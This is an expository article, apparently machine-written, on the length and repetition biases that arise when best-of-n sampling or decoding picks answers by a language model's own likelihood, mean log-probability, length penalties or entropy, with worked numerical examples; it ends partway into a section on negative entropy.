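# Length and repetition biases when model answers are chosen by likelihood or self-certainty

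## Choosing among sampled answers by the model's own probabilities

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model. A program has the model write n answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring answer. The scores usually come from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. They can also come from the language model itself, because it assigns a probability to every word it writes, and these together give the probability of the whole answer.

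Getting the model's own probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but they are unreliable for choosing answers. The single most probable answer is often blank or repetitive, and the usual corrections (dividing by the length of the answer, or measuring how certain the model was at each step) can also favour particular lengths and styles. A length bias is a preference for short or long answers because of their length. A repetition bias is a preference for text that repeats the same words.

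### From tokens to the probability of a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so length for a model means the number of tokens. English tokens mostly match English words, but the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens.

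Jurafsky and Martin's running example is the opening "So long and thanks for". A model given these words might compute a next-token distribution with probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The model adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution. After "all", for example, "the" gets 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for the company's older text-completion interface, describes this token as the separator between documents in training. Like any other token in the vocabulary, it has a probability at every step, including the first, so a model can pick it immediately and produce an empty answer.

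The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed given everything before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

So "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a complete answer, the last factor is the probability of stopping there.

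### Sampling, greedy decoding, beam search and the mode

Sampling picks the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, so about a third of the continuations above would begin with "the". A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before a token is picked. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens, because even though each one is improbable, together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences.

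Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, so the same prompt always gives the same text, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as generic and often quite repetitive. That text is also not necessarily the most probable one. Suppose "all" is the most probable first word, but no word after it has a probability above 0.5, while "the" is followed by a word with a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding would start with "all" and produce a pair with a probability of at most 0.22, although the pair starting with "the" has a probability of 0.30.

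Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial texts at each step. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the search extends each partial text with every possible next token, scores the results by probability, and keeps the top K. With K set to 2, the search would keep both "all" and "the" and find the better pair. Translation systems have used beam search widely.

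The mode is the single most probable complete text under the model. Greedy decoding and beam search are fast heuristics for approximating it. Finding it exactly is easier than the number of possible texts suggests, because each added token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1 and so can never raise it. A search can therefore abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete text found so far. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used a search of this kind in *MAP's not dead yet* to find the exact modes of models with seven billion parameters.

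### Best-of-n, with a reward model and without one

Best-of-n works on finished answers. The program first draws n answers by sampling (greedy decoding would only give n copies of one text). It then computes a score *v*(*y*) for each answer and returns the one with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y^{(1)}, \ldots, y^{(n)}\}} v(y)$$

The model's parameters do not change, and the program can only choose among the answers it sampled. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one is correct but does not ensure that the scorer will pick a correct one.

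The usual scorer is a reward model, a separately trained model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe how developers train one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits a function *r* so that the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula depends only on differences between rewards, which are enough to rank answers to the same prompt.

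In one of their example pairs, the question is who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking the latest sources. It is more up to date, but also much longer and more cautious, and the preference label doesn't show the reward model which of these properties made it the preferred answer.

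A larger n raises the expected reward but requires more generation (*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, 2026). But Welleck and colleagues warn that if the reward model is imperfect, best-of-n may return an undesirable answer that scores well, a failure they call reward over-optimization.

The language model's own probabilities can replace the reward model. The steps stay the same, except that *v*(*y*) is computed from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) includes a method called sample-and-rank, which samples several replies and keeps the most probable. OpenAI's completion interface has a setting, `best_of`, that does nearly the same thing. The server generates up to 20 completions and returns the one with "the highest log probability per token".

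Choosing answers by the model's own probabilities is attractive largely because it saves the work of training and running a separate reward model. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, observe that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the model it judges, and that its predictions become unreliable on inputs unlike its training data. Training one also requires collecting human comparisons. The token probabilities already exist once the model has written its answers, so scoring adds almost no computation. Generating n answers still takes about n times as much computation as generating one, and OpenAI cautions on its page that `best_of` can use up a customer's token quota quickly.

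Self-consistency also avoids the need for a reward model, by taking a majority vote over the final answers of several samples. It suits mathematics problems, where forty samples may well end in the same number. Ten programs or ten essays will rarely match, however, so each candidate gets one vote and the result is a tie. A variant called universal self-consistency instead prompts the model to pick the most consistent response. This requires all the samples to fit into the model's context at once, and Kang and colleagues cite evidence that the variant got worse on a set of school mathematics problems when the number of samples went from 8 to 16. A probability score is computed separately for each answer, so the answers do not have to match or fit into one context.

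Choosing answers this way requires access to the model's probabilities. Anyone running a model on their own machine has them, but companies that sell access to models increasingly withhold them, according to Welleck and colleagues. OpenAI's completion interface returns log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, plus the sampled token. That is enough to compute a score based on the chosen tokens, but not one that needs the whole distribution.

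### Several scores for one answer

The probability of a long text is a tiny number, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The summed log-probability of an answer, also called its log-likelihood, is

$$S(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position *t*. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so a better score is one closer to zero. The mean log-probability divides this sum by the number of tokens, *S*(*y*)/*T*. Perplexity is exp(−*S*(*y*)/*T*), and here lower is better. It gives the effective number of options: a perplexity of 5 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a fair draw among five. Kang and colleagues point out that mean log-probability and perplexity always select the same answer, because each is a simple function of the other.

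Entropy measures something else. It describes how spread out the next-token distribution is, whichever token the model goes on to write:

$$H_t = -\sum_{j} p_t(j) \log p_t(j)$$

Here $p_t(j)$ is the probability of token *j* at position *t*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Low entropy means a few tokens have nearly all the probability.

The example below uses the continuation "all the fish". The first two steps use Jurafsky and Martin's numbers and treat the four words they list at each step as the whole vocabulary. The third step uses invented probabilities of 0.50 for "fish" and 0.25 for each of two other words.

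| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Entropy at that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | −0.82 | 1.21 |
| the | 0.77 | −0.26 | 0.71 |
| fish | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.04 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.17. The summed log-probability is −1.78, the mean is −0.59, the perplexity is 1.81, and the average entropy is 0.99. If the model had sampled "of" at the second step, which had a probability of only 0.02, the log-probability at that step would have dropped to −3.91, but the entropy would still have been 0.71. Scores based on log-probability therefore penalize a very unlikely token sampled where the model was fairly certain, while the entropy at that step does not depend on which token was sampled.

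Like entropy, newer scores such as self-certainty and token confidence depend on the distribution over tokens, not on which token the model sampled. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform, while token confidence uses only the few likeliest tokens.

Entropy also applies to whole texts. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measure diversity by the entropy of a model's distribution over complete outputs. A model can vary its output far more when asked for a story than when a prompt has only one right answer.

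### What degenerate text looks like

Degenerate text is output without useful content, and a few kinds come up again and again.

The simplest case is when the most probable answer is empty. Yoshida and colleagues gave a translation model a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The most probable output was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best 12-token output, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", had a log-probability of −9.60, making it about five times less probable. Larger models can also favor outputs that are effectively empty. For 46 of 1,000 prompts, the most probable output from Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model tuned to follow instructions, was a "nooutput" placeholder tag.

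The empty translation's log-probability of −7.91 means that plain sampling produces it roughly 1 time in 2,700. A batch of 64 samples would contain it only about 2 percent of the time, and a batch of 1,000 about 31 percent of the time. Because it is the mode, it would have the highest summed log-probability in any batch that contained it. Best-of-n with a small n therefore gives some protection against a bad mode, but the protection weakens as n grows.

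Evasive answers are harder to fault individually. Zhang and colleagues give the example "I don't know", which is a reasonable and common reply. But a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless. The phrase is likely to get a high probability because it fits after almost any question.

Looping text, which repeats itself or the prompt, can have a higher likelihood than a sensible answer. Zhang and colleagues show a continuation of a complaint about a company's phone menu that opens with "link to a phone number here" and then reproduces the prompt from the beginning. Its log-probability was −23, compared with −86 for a sensible continuation and −229 for gibberish. They named this pattern the likelihood trap, in which quality rises with likelihood up to a point and then falls.

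Answers can also be cut off before they are complete. In one of Yoshida and colleagues' translation tests, which forced every output to a set length, ordinary beam search produced this translation of a remark about rain not helping: Andrada said, "It's not going to". In everyday use, answers are more often cut off by a cap on tokens (OpenAI's completion interface stops at 16 unless the user sets another limit) or by an end-of-text token that comes too early.

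Such outputs also appear in ordinary sampling, not only in searches for the mode. Kang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of competition mathematics problems. Some solutions never reached an answer, often because they looped, stopped early or rambled on, and these tended to score as more confident than the rest when confidence was measured by perplexity. Selecting by perplexity can therefore pick a failed solution even when the samples include correct ones.

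Reward models can be biased for a different reason. They learn from human comparisons and can pick up whatever features the preferred answers tended to have, including length. A score computed from the language model's own probabilities doesn't involve a separate judge trained on such comparisons. However, developers commonly tune the language model itself on preference data before sampling, so its probabilities may already reflect some of the same preferences. Does selecting answers by the model's own confidence avoid the biases of reward models, or does it introduce others?

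## Mathematical arguments: why the most probable text can be poor

Some of the problems with choosing answers by likelihood come from arithmetic alone and would remain even if a model had learned the distribution of its training text perfectly.

### The most probable outcome may almost never happen

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, although most people would expect about 60. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to show how little the most probable outcome can resemble the usual ones. The sequence of 100 heads has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, because 40 of its factors are 0.4 instead of 0.6. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they come up about 8 percent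 of the time.

Information theorists call the usual outcomes the typical set. For a process with entropy *H* per symbol, it contains the sequences of length *T* that satisfy

$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(y) - H \right| < \varepsilon$$

for some small ε. The coin has an entropy of 0.67 nats per flip (nats are the units that go with natural logarithms), while the run of 100 heads comes to only 0.51. As sequences get longer, the typical set takes up nearly all the probability, often without including the most probable sequence.

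In text, heads corresponds to a predictable word. Human writing contains many predictable words but also regularly includes less predictable ones, so a text made up only of predictable words is as odd as 100 heads in a row.

The analogy is loose, though, because the theorem about typical sets assumes that the same rules apply at every position and that one long sample reveals the statistics of the whole process. Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, point out that standard language models meet neither condition, partly because nothing can follow the end-of-text token. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) generalizes the theorem to language models. An untypical sequence also isn't necessarily bad. If tails stood for typing errors, for example, the user would want 100 heads.

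Best-of-n also favors probable outputs much less strongly than a search for the mode does. If a program generates 64 runs of 100 flips of the coin and keeps the most probable run, that run will usually have around 71 heads.

### Stopping early

Long texts have very small probabilities, because every token adds another factor below 1. An empty answer has only one factor, the probability of stopping at once.

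Suppose that probability is 1 percent. The other 99 percent goes to real answers, but they have to share it. If every token in an answer has a probability of 0.9, which is very predictable text, the answer drops below 1 percent once it reaches 44 tokens. With a probability of 0.5 per token, it takes seven. In general, an empty answer with probability *q* beats every answer longer than

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/q)}{s}$$

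tokens, where *s* is the answer's average surprisal, meaning the negative log-probability per token.

Making empty answers rarer helps little because only the logarithm of *q* matters. Yoshida and colleagues measured an average probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the empty answer in the original seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in Guanaco, a version tuned for chat. For text with a probability of 0.5 per token, this 44-fold reduction only raises the length at which the empty answer becomes more probable than the text from 14 tokens to 19.

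The same arithmetic favours answers that stop partway. If a model has a 5 percent chance of stopping after its first sentence, the one-sentence answer is more probable than every longer version whose remaining text has a probability below 5 percent.

A model can get the distribution of lengths about right even when its mode, the single most probable output, is empty. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (MAP decoding is the usual name for searching for the mode), Eikema and Aziz (2020) trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. Ordinary samples from these models matched the lengths of human translations reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short.

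### Junk against variety

Now suppose that a share ε of the training data consists of one fixed junk string, and that the good answers to a prompt divide the rest evenly among exp(*H*) options, where *H* is their entropy in nats. A perfectly trained model reproduces these proportions. Each good answer then has a probability of (1 − ε)exp(−*H*), and the junk string becomes the mode when

$$H > \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} \approx \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

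If one training example in a thousand is junk, the threshold is about 6.9 nats, or roughly a thousand equally good answers. With half a nat of uncertainty about each token in a good answer, only 14 tokens are enough to pass it. Cutting the junk to one example in a trillion raises the threshold to 27.6 nats, which takes 56 tokens to pass.

Yoshida and colleagues work through a version with ten junk strings. If a simple sentence has 20 valid translations, junk must make up more than a third of the data to become the mode. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, a junk share of 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough. If one in a trillion training examples were junk, a perfect model's most probable abstract would be junk, but sampling from the model would produce junk only once in a trillion abstracts.

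The threshold is less exact for real answers because they are not all equally likely. The most common good answer always has at least the average share, so the junk may have to be more common than the formula suggests. But open-ended prompts rarely have one wording common enough to raise the threshold much.

A 2018 experiment by Ott and colleagues gives the argument some support. They added training pairs whose "translation" was just a copy of the source sentence. According to Yoshida and colleagues, searches for high-probability output then produced degenerate text more often, especially where the model was more uncertain. Copies are about as long as real translations, so correcting a score for length would not remove them.

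### When likelihood is a good guide

The argument favours likelihood if the proportions are reversed. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model trained on good 100-word stories in which each word has a 1 in 10 chance of being misspelled. A sampled story has ten misspellings on average, and only about 3 in 100,000 have none (0.9¹⁰⁰). But the most probable story has no errors, because at every position the correct spelling is more probable than any particular misspelling. Picking the most probable of 64 samples would also help, usually giving a story with three or four errors.

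Choosing by likelihood works well when there are few right answers and many wrong ones, as with a short sentence that has an obvious translation. In one of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, the most probable translation, "Now I'm your family", is correct and has a probability of about 8 percent, so a batch of 64 samples would almost certainly contain it.

Even when a mathematics problem has one correct result and the probability is concentrated on it, the most probable text can be wrong, because the model's score applies to the complete text, including the working. Suppose that a thousand different derivations lead to the correct number, each with a probability of 0.0005, and that one text with a common mistake has a probability of 0.002. Half of all samples are correct, but the most probable single text is the one with the mistake. Self-consistency avoids this problem because its vote in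 effect adds up the probabilities of all the derivations that reach the same result.

### The theory of sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, provide the most developed theory in favour of likelihood. They start by observing that models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. Finding the most probable answer can be computationally intractable, whereas computing the probability of a given answer is easy. A model may therefore give a good answer a relatively high probability without often producing it. They define sharpening as any process that shifts a model's output towards answers that the model itself scores highly. In most of their theorems, the score is the summed log-probability.

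Best-of-n is the simplest way to sharpen. If *p*\* is the probability of the mode, then best-of-n returns the mode with a probability of at least 1 − ρ whenever

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{p^*}$$

Each sample misses the mode with probability 1 − *p*\*, so n misses in a row become unlikely once n is several times 1/*p*\*. If answers nearly as probable as the mode are also acceptable, *p*\* can be their combined probability, and fewer samples are needed. For a 95 percent chance of success, finding "Now I'm your family" takes 38 samples, and finding the empty translation of the Thai bombing headline takes about 8,200.

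The crucial condition is coverage, meaning that the model must already give its most probable answer a reasonable probability, *p*\*. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by averaging 1/*p*\* over prompts. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with this average. The average can itself grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

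Training can build the sharpening into the model, so users don't need to draw many samples. One approach fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n winners, and it also needs coverage. Another uses reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for this approach also require a margin, meaning that the mode must be more probable than every other answer by some fixed factor. If the top two answers are almost equally probable, their rewards are almost equal, and training has to be extremely precise to separate them. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it compares the two rewards and takes the larger. However, reinforcement learning can explore answers deliberately, which removes the dependence on coverage for some classes of model.

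These theorems are about reaching the most probable answer. It is an assumption that this answer is a good one, and Huang and colleagues themselves call the assumption "tacit". Their setup for language models also gives every answer the same length, which leaves out the early-stopping problem.

Their experiments partly support the assumption. For three of the four combinations of model and task they plotted, correct answers clearly tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones, and for the fourth the difference was less clear. But real answers vary in length, and accuracy sometimes fell as n grew. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on school mathematics problems, selection favoured short answers that skipped the step-by-step working. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar condition for training. Sharpening works when the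 model's initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly when it doesn't.

### Is the model at fault, or the search for the mode?

Researchers in machine translation have long known that searching harder for probable translations can make the results worse. Eikema and Aziz disagreed with the many researchers who blamed the models or their training. They argued that the mode, the single most probable translation, is very weak evidence of what a model has learned, because it has such a small share of the probability.

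Eikema and Aziz drw 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of all the distinct translations. For sentences like those in the training data, these translations covered between 16 and 58 percent of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1 percent, and the beam search translation was missing from the samples more than nine times out of ten. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode, the single most probable translation, is "essentially arbitrary". They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples a set of translations and returns the one most similar to the others. An occasional empty output does no harm with this method, because it resembles nothing else in the set.

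*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is inadequate but looks for a different reason by asking what causes bad modes to occur. This seems the better question, because a text can have a tiny share of the probability and still be good. The error-free story in the spelling example has a tiny share, and it is the best text the model can produce. A small share shows that the mode is unrepresentative, but the mode is poor only if it has some other fault, such as containing junk or stopping early.

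Sometimes the problem does come from errors in the model. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write the last sentence of five-sentence stories. Although the training data was clean, the model gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000. They attributed this to behavior from its earlier training that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten.

*If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?* (Meister, Vieira and Cotterell, 2020) bases another explanation on the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. For example, the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for" spreads information more evenly because, without it, the word "you" both marks the start of a new clause and begins its content.

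Stopping immediately makes surprisal about as uneven as it can be, since one very surprising token replaces a series of mildly surprising ones. Exact search will choose that token if it lowers the total surprisal. Beam search tends to avoid it, because it keeps only the most probable options at each step. Meister and colleagues tested this idea by adding a penalty to exact search for every token more surprising than the most probable one available. Exact search then produced translations about as good as those from beam search, which suggests that beam search succeeds partly because it fails to find the most probable text.

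In their 2022 work on the probability-quality paradox, Meister and colleagues make a related claim about whole texts, that human-like text should contain about as much information as the model's entropy. They had people rate stories and summaries produced by several decoding methods. The information content of human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to contain too little information. The pattern remained after they divided information content by text length.

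If this is right, a program choosing among samples should prefer an answer whose log-probability is average for that prompt over the one with the highest. When there is only one good answer, the entropy is close to zero and the two rules give the same answer. However, the evidence is correlational. The methods tested included greedy and beam search, which tend to produce text that is both low in information and repetitive, so raters may have been objecting to the repetition. Meister and colleagues' locally typical sampling, which favours words whose surprisal is close to the expected value at that point, reduced repetition compared with two common sampling methods.

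### How far best-of-n can move the output

The arguments about the mode apply to best-of-n only as far as best-of-n approaches the mode. One way to measure this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of selected answers, π⁽ⁿ⁾, and the model's original distribution, π:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi^{(n)}(y) \ln \frac{\pi^{(n)}(y)}{\pi(y)} \;\leq\; \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

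The divergence is zero when selection changes nothing. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression on the right, which many papers had treated as the exact value, is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to turn up twice in a batch, but it can be far too high when a few answers are common. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

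At n = 64 the bound is about 3.2 nats. Making the biased coin produce 100 heads every time would take 51 nats, and so more than 10²² samples. For long, varied answers, best-of-n with any practical n stays far from such a mode.

Junk is much easier to reach, because a single string can have a fairly high probability. Best-of-n selection can multiply an output's probability by at most n, and the increase is close to n-fold for the mode when the mode is rare. The table shows how often best-of-n would return a junk output that is the mode, for two values of its original probability.

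| n | Bound on KL divergence (nats) | Junk returned if its probability is 0.001 | Junk returned if its probability is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 3.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The likelihood trap can affect a small batch in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the texts with likelihoods above the point where quality began to fall had less than 0.5 percent of the total probability. If they had 0.5 percent, a batch of 64 would contain at least one of them about 27 percent of the time, and selection by summed log-probability would then return one.

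## What each scoring formula rewards

The common scores treat the same answers differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a program has sampled three answers to one question. A is a three-token evasion, with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. B is a correct answer of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. C is a 200-token loop that stops only at the length limit. Its first 20 tokens have a probability of 0.6 each and the other 180 have 0.99 each, because a model often assigns the next token a probability close to 1 once it has started repeating itself. The program should return B, but few of the standard formulas rank it first.

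### The sum and the mean

The summed log-probability is −1.02 for A, −8.93 for B and −12.03 for C. A scores highest because every extra token lowers the sum. The text with the highest possible sum is the model's mode, which is often empty. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used exact search to find the highest-scoring translation of each sentence under an English–German model, and for 51.8 percent of the sentences that translation was empty.

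Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, describe the probability of stopping immediately as a budget, because any longer translation must have a higher total probability to be chosen. In their example, "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", the empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1. This made it only the 622nd most probable option at the first step, but the correct translation had fallen below −10.1 by its third step. If the model overestimates the chance of stopping, later steps can't correct the error, because an empty translation has no further tokens to lower its score.

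The mean log-probability is the most common correction. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, trace its use in neural translation to RNNSearch, a 2014 system, and Murray and Chiang trace the idea further, to work on recognizing chords in audio. The mean deals well with empty answers. The empty translation of the Thai bombing headline has only one token, so its mean is the same as its total, −7.91, while the 12-token translation improves from a total of −9.60 to a mean of −0.80.

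In the example, though, the means are −0.34 for A, −0.22 for B and −0.06 for C, so C, the loop, scores highest. An extra token raises the mean whenever it is more probable than the geometric average of the tokens before it. A long run of predictable tokens can therefore offset improbable early ones, and B would need an average probability of 0.94 per token to beat C. B would still lose if the loop ended with a stop token. When the loop's next token has a probability of 0.99, stopping has a probability of at most 0.01. A stop token at 0.01 would subtract 4.6 nats from C's total, but averaged over 201 tokens this lowers C's mean only to −0.08.

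The mean log-probability also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. A rare name with a probability of 0.25 has a mean of −1.39 if it is a single token. If the tokenizer splits the name into two tokens and the second is certain given the first, the mean is −0.69. The sum is −1.39 in both cases.

### Dividing by a power of the length

If the sum prefers answers that are too short and the mean prefers predictable padding, it is natural to try something in between:

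$$\frac{S(y)}{T^{a}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

With *a* = 0 the score is the sum of the token log-probabilities, and with *a* = 1 it is their mean. An extra token raises the score if its surprisal is below roughly *a* times the average surprisal so far, so when *a* is lower, padding must be more predictable to raise the score.

Among these three answers, no value of *a* makes B the winner, because B beats A only when *a* is above 0.84 and beats C only when *a* is below 0.19. A wins until *a* reaches about 0.59, and C wins from there on, so tuning *a* only changes which of the two bad answers the program returns.

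Google's engineers went through several versions of this correction, according to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They first divided by the length, then by the length to a power (0.6 to 0.7 usually worked best), and finally by

$$lp(T) = \frac{(5+T)^a}{(5+1)^a}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so it does not affect the ranking. Adding 5 to each length reduces the ratio between lengths, especially when one output is short. C is 67 times as long as A, but the ratio inside the formula is only 26. This moves the point at which C overtakes A to *a* = 0.76. At 0.2, the value Google used in most of its experiments, A wins.

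Google's full score also includes a coverage penalty, which concerns content more directly. A translation model's attention weights indicate how much it draws on each source word as it writes. The penalty adds up the attention each source word received and lowers the score if any source word's total is below 1, as happens when a translation skips part of the sentence. On English–French development data, the best setting with length normalization alone raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.2. The coverage penalty alone raised it to 31.4, and combining the two did no better. This suggests that much of the benefit of length normalization in translation comes from avoiding omissions. A question to a chatbot has no comparable list of words that the answer must cover.

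Both corrections mattered much less once Google also trained the model by reinforcement learning on translation quality. A value of *a* tuned on one model may therefore be wrong for another, even if the two differ only in their final stage of training.

### A bonus for each token

Another correction adds a fixed bonus γ for every token:

$$S(y) + \gamma T$$

Yang and colleagues write that Baidu's translation system borrowed the per-token bonus, γ, from older statistical systems in 2016. A token raises the score if its surprisal is below γ, that is, if its probability is above exp(−γ). With a bonus of 0.7, any token with a probability above about 0.5 raises the score.

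This makes the bonus more dangerous than the mean when a model loops. Each further repetition at probability 0.99 adds 0.69 to the score, so the score grows without limit and the highest-scoring text is as long as the program allows, whereas the mean of an endless loop only approaches −0.01. In the example, C overtakes A once the bonus exceeds 0.056, and B never wins.

Murray and Chiang tuned the bonus by raising it when the system's translations were shorter than the human ones and lowering it when they were longer. This rule matches lengths but doesn't directly measure quality. The tuned values ranged from 0.35 to 1.20, depending on the language pair and beam width, and the formula would select C at any of them. They also considered tuning Google's *a* this way, but the rule pushed it towards infinity.

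For ordinary text, a sensible value for the bonus γ is the average surprisal per token of good answers. The bonus then cancels the surprisal of an average token, so length stops mattering. But the same value has to be used for every prompt, and a loop has far lower surprisal than the text used to set γ, so each repeated token tends to raise the score.

A cap on the bonus fixes the worst of this. The bounded word reward, which Yang and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Huang, Zhao and Ma, pays the bonus only up to an expected length *L*:

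$$S(y) + \gamma \min(T, L)$$

With a bonus of 0.7 and an expected length of 40, B wins. Any expected length from 15 to 44 gives the same result.

| Score | A (evasion) | B (correct) | C (loop) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −1.02 | −8.93 | −12.03 | A |
| Mean | −0.34 | −0.22 | −0.06 | C |
| Sum divided by T^0.5 | −0.59 | −1.41 | −0.85 | A |
| Sum divided by T^0.65 | −0.50 | −0.81 | −0.38 | C |
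| Google's variant, a = 0.2 | −0.96 | −5.97 | −5.93 | A |
| Bonus of 0.7 per token | 1.08 | 19.07 | 127.97 | C |
| Same bonus, capped at 40 tokens | 1.08 | 19.07 | 15.97 | B |

Using the cap requires predicting the right length. This is feasible in translation because the length of the source sentence is a good guide, and Yang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the ratio of translation length to source length. It is much harder for a question that could have a one-line or a page-long answer. The cap also only stops a loop from scoring higher because it is long. A 40-token loop that became predictable after 10 tokens would have a sum of −5.41 and would still beat B.

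Yang and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the mean for outputs shorter than the predicted length. This rules out A, but C still scores highest because it loops for long enough to avoid the penalty.

### Tokens that are nearly forced

These corrections all measure length by counting tokens, as if each token were an equally hard choice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, show that this assumption causes problems in recommender systems where a language model suggests a product by writing its title. To prevent the model from inventing products, the program allows only tokens that continue a title in the catalogue. There may be hundreds of valid tokens early in a title, but later there may be only one or two, and the model gives them a probability close to 1.

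Li and colleagues sorted products into five groups by title length, each making up an equal share of the purchases in the test data. An unbiased system would recommend from all five about equally. Ranking by the sum produced too many short titles, while dividing by length produced too many long ones, because long titles contain a higher proportion of nearly forced tokens, which raise the average whether or not the customer wants the product. On the two datasets where they varied the power *a*, accuracy was highest near *a* = 0. They also checked whether short titles were more popular and found that they were not overrepresented in the training data.

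Suppose title X consists of two tokens, each chosen from 16 options and each with a probability of 0.3. Title Y also starts with two choices among 16, each with a probability of 0.2, but then has six forced tokens, each with a probability of 1. X is the better match at both real choices, and its summed log-probability is higher (−2.41 against −3.22). However, Y has the higher mean log-probability per token (−0.40 against −1.20), so Y is selected when titles are scored by the mean.

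Li and colleagues' remedy replaces the token count with the amount of choice. If *m*ₜ is the number of valid tokens at step *t*, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_t \log_2 (m_t)\, \log p_t(y_t)}{\sum_t \log_2 (m_t)}$$

A forced token has *m*ₜ = 1 and a weight of zero, so it drops out of both sums. X now scores −1.20 and Y −1.61. On the toy dataset, removing this correction from the full system lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.0195 to 0.0130. Removing only the other correction, which adjusts how much attention the model pays to long titles in a customer's history, lowered it to 0.0192.

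The remedy does not carry over directly to ordinary text. Without a catalogue, every token in the vocabulary is valid at every step, so all the weights are equal and the formula reduces to the mean. Ordinary text still has the same problem, because the preceding text almost determines the second half of a long name, a closing bracket, a passage copied from the prompt and each further repetition in a loop. These all raise an answer's mean log-probability without improving the answer.

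### Negative entropy

The remaining scores ignore which token the model sampled. The simplest is the negative of the average entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

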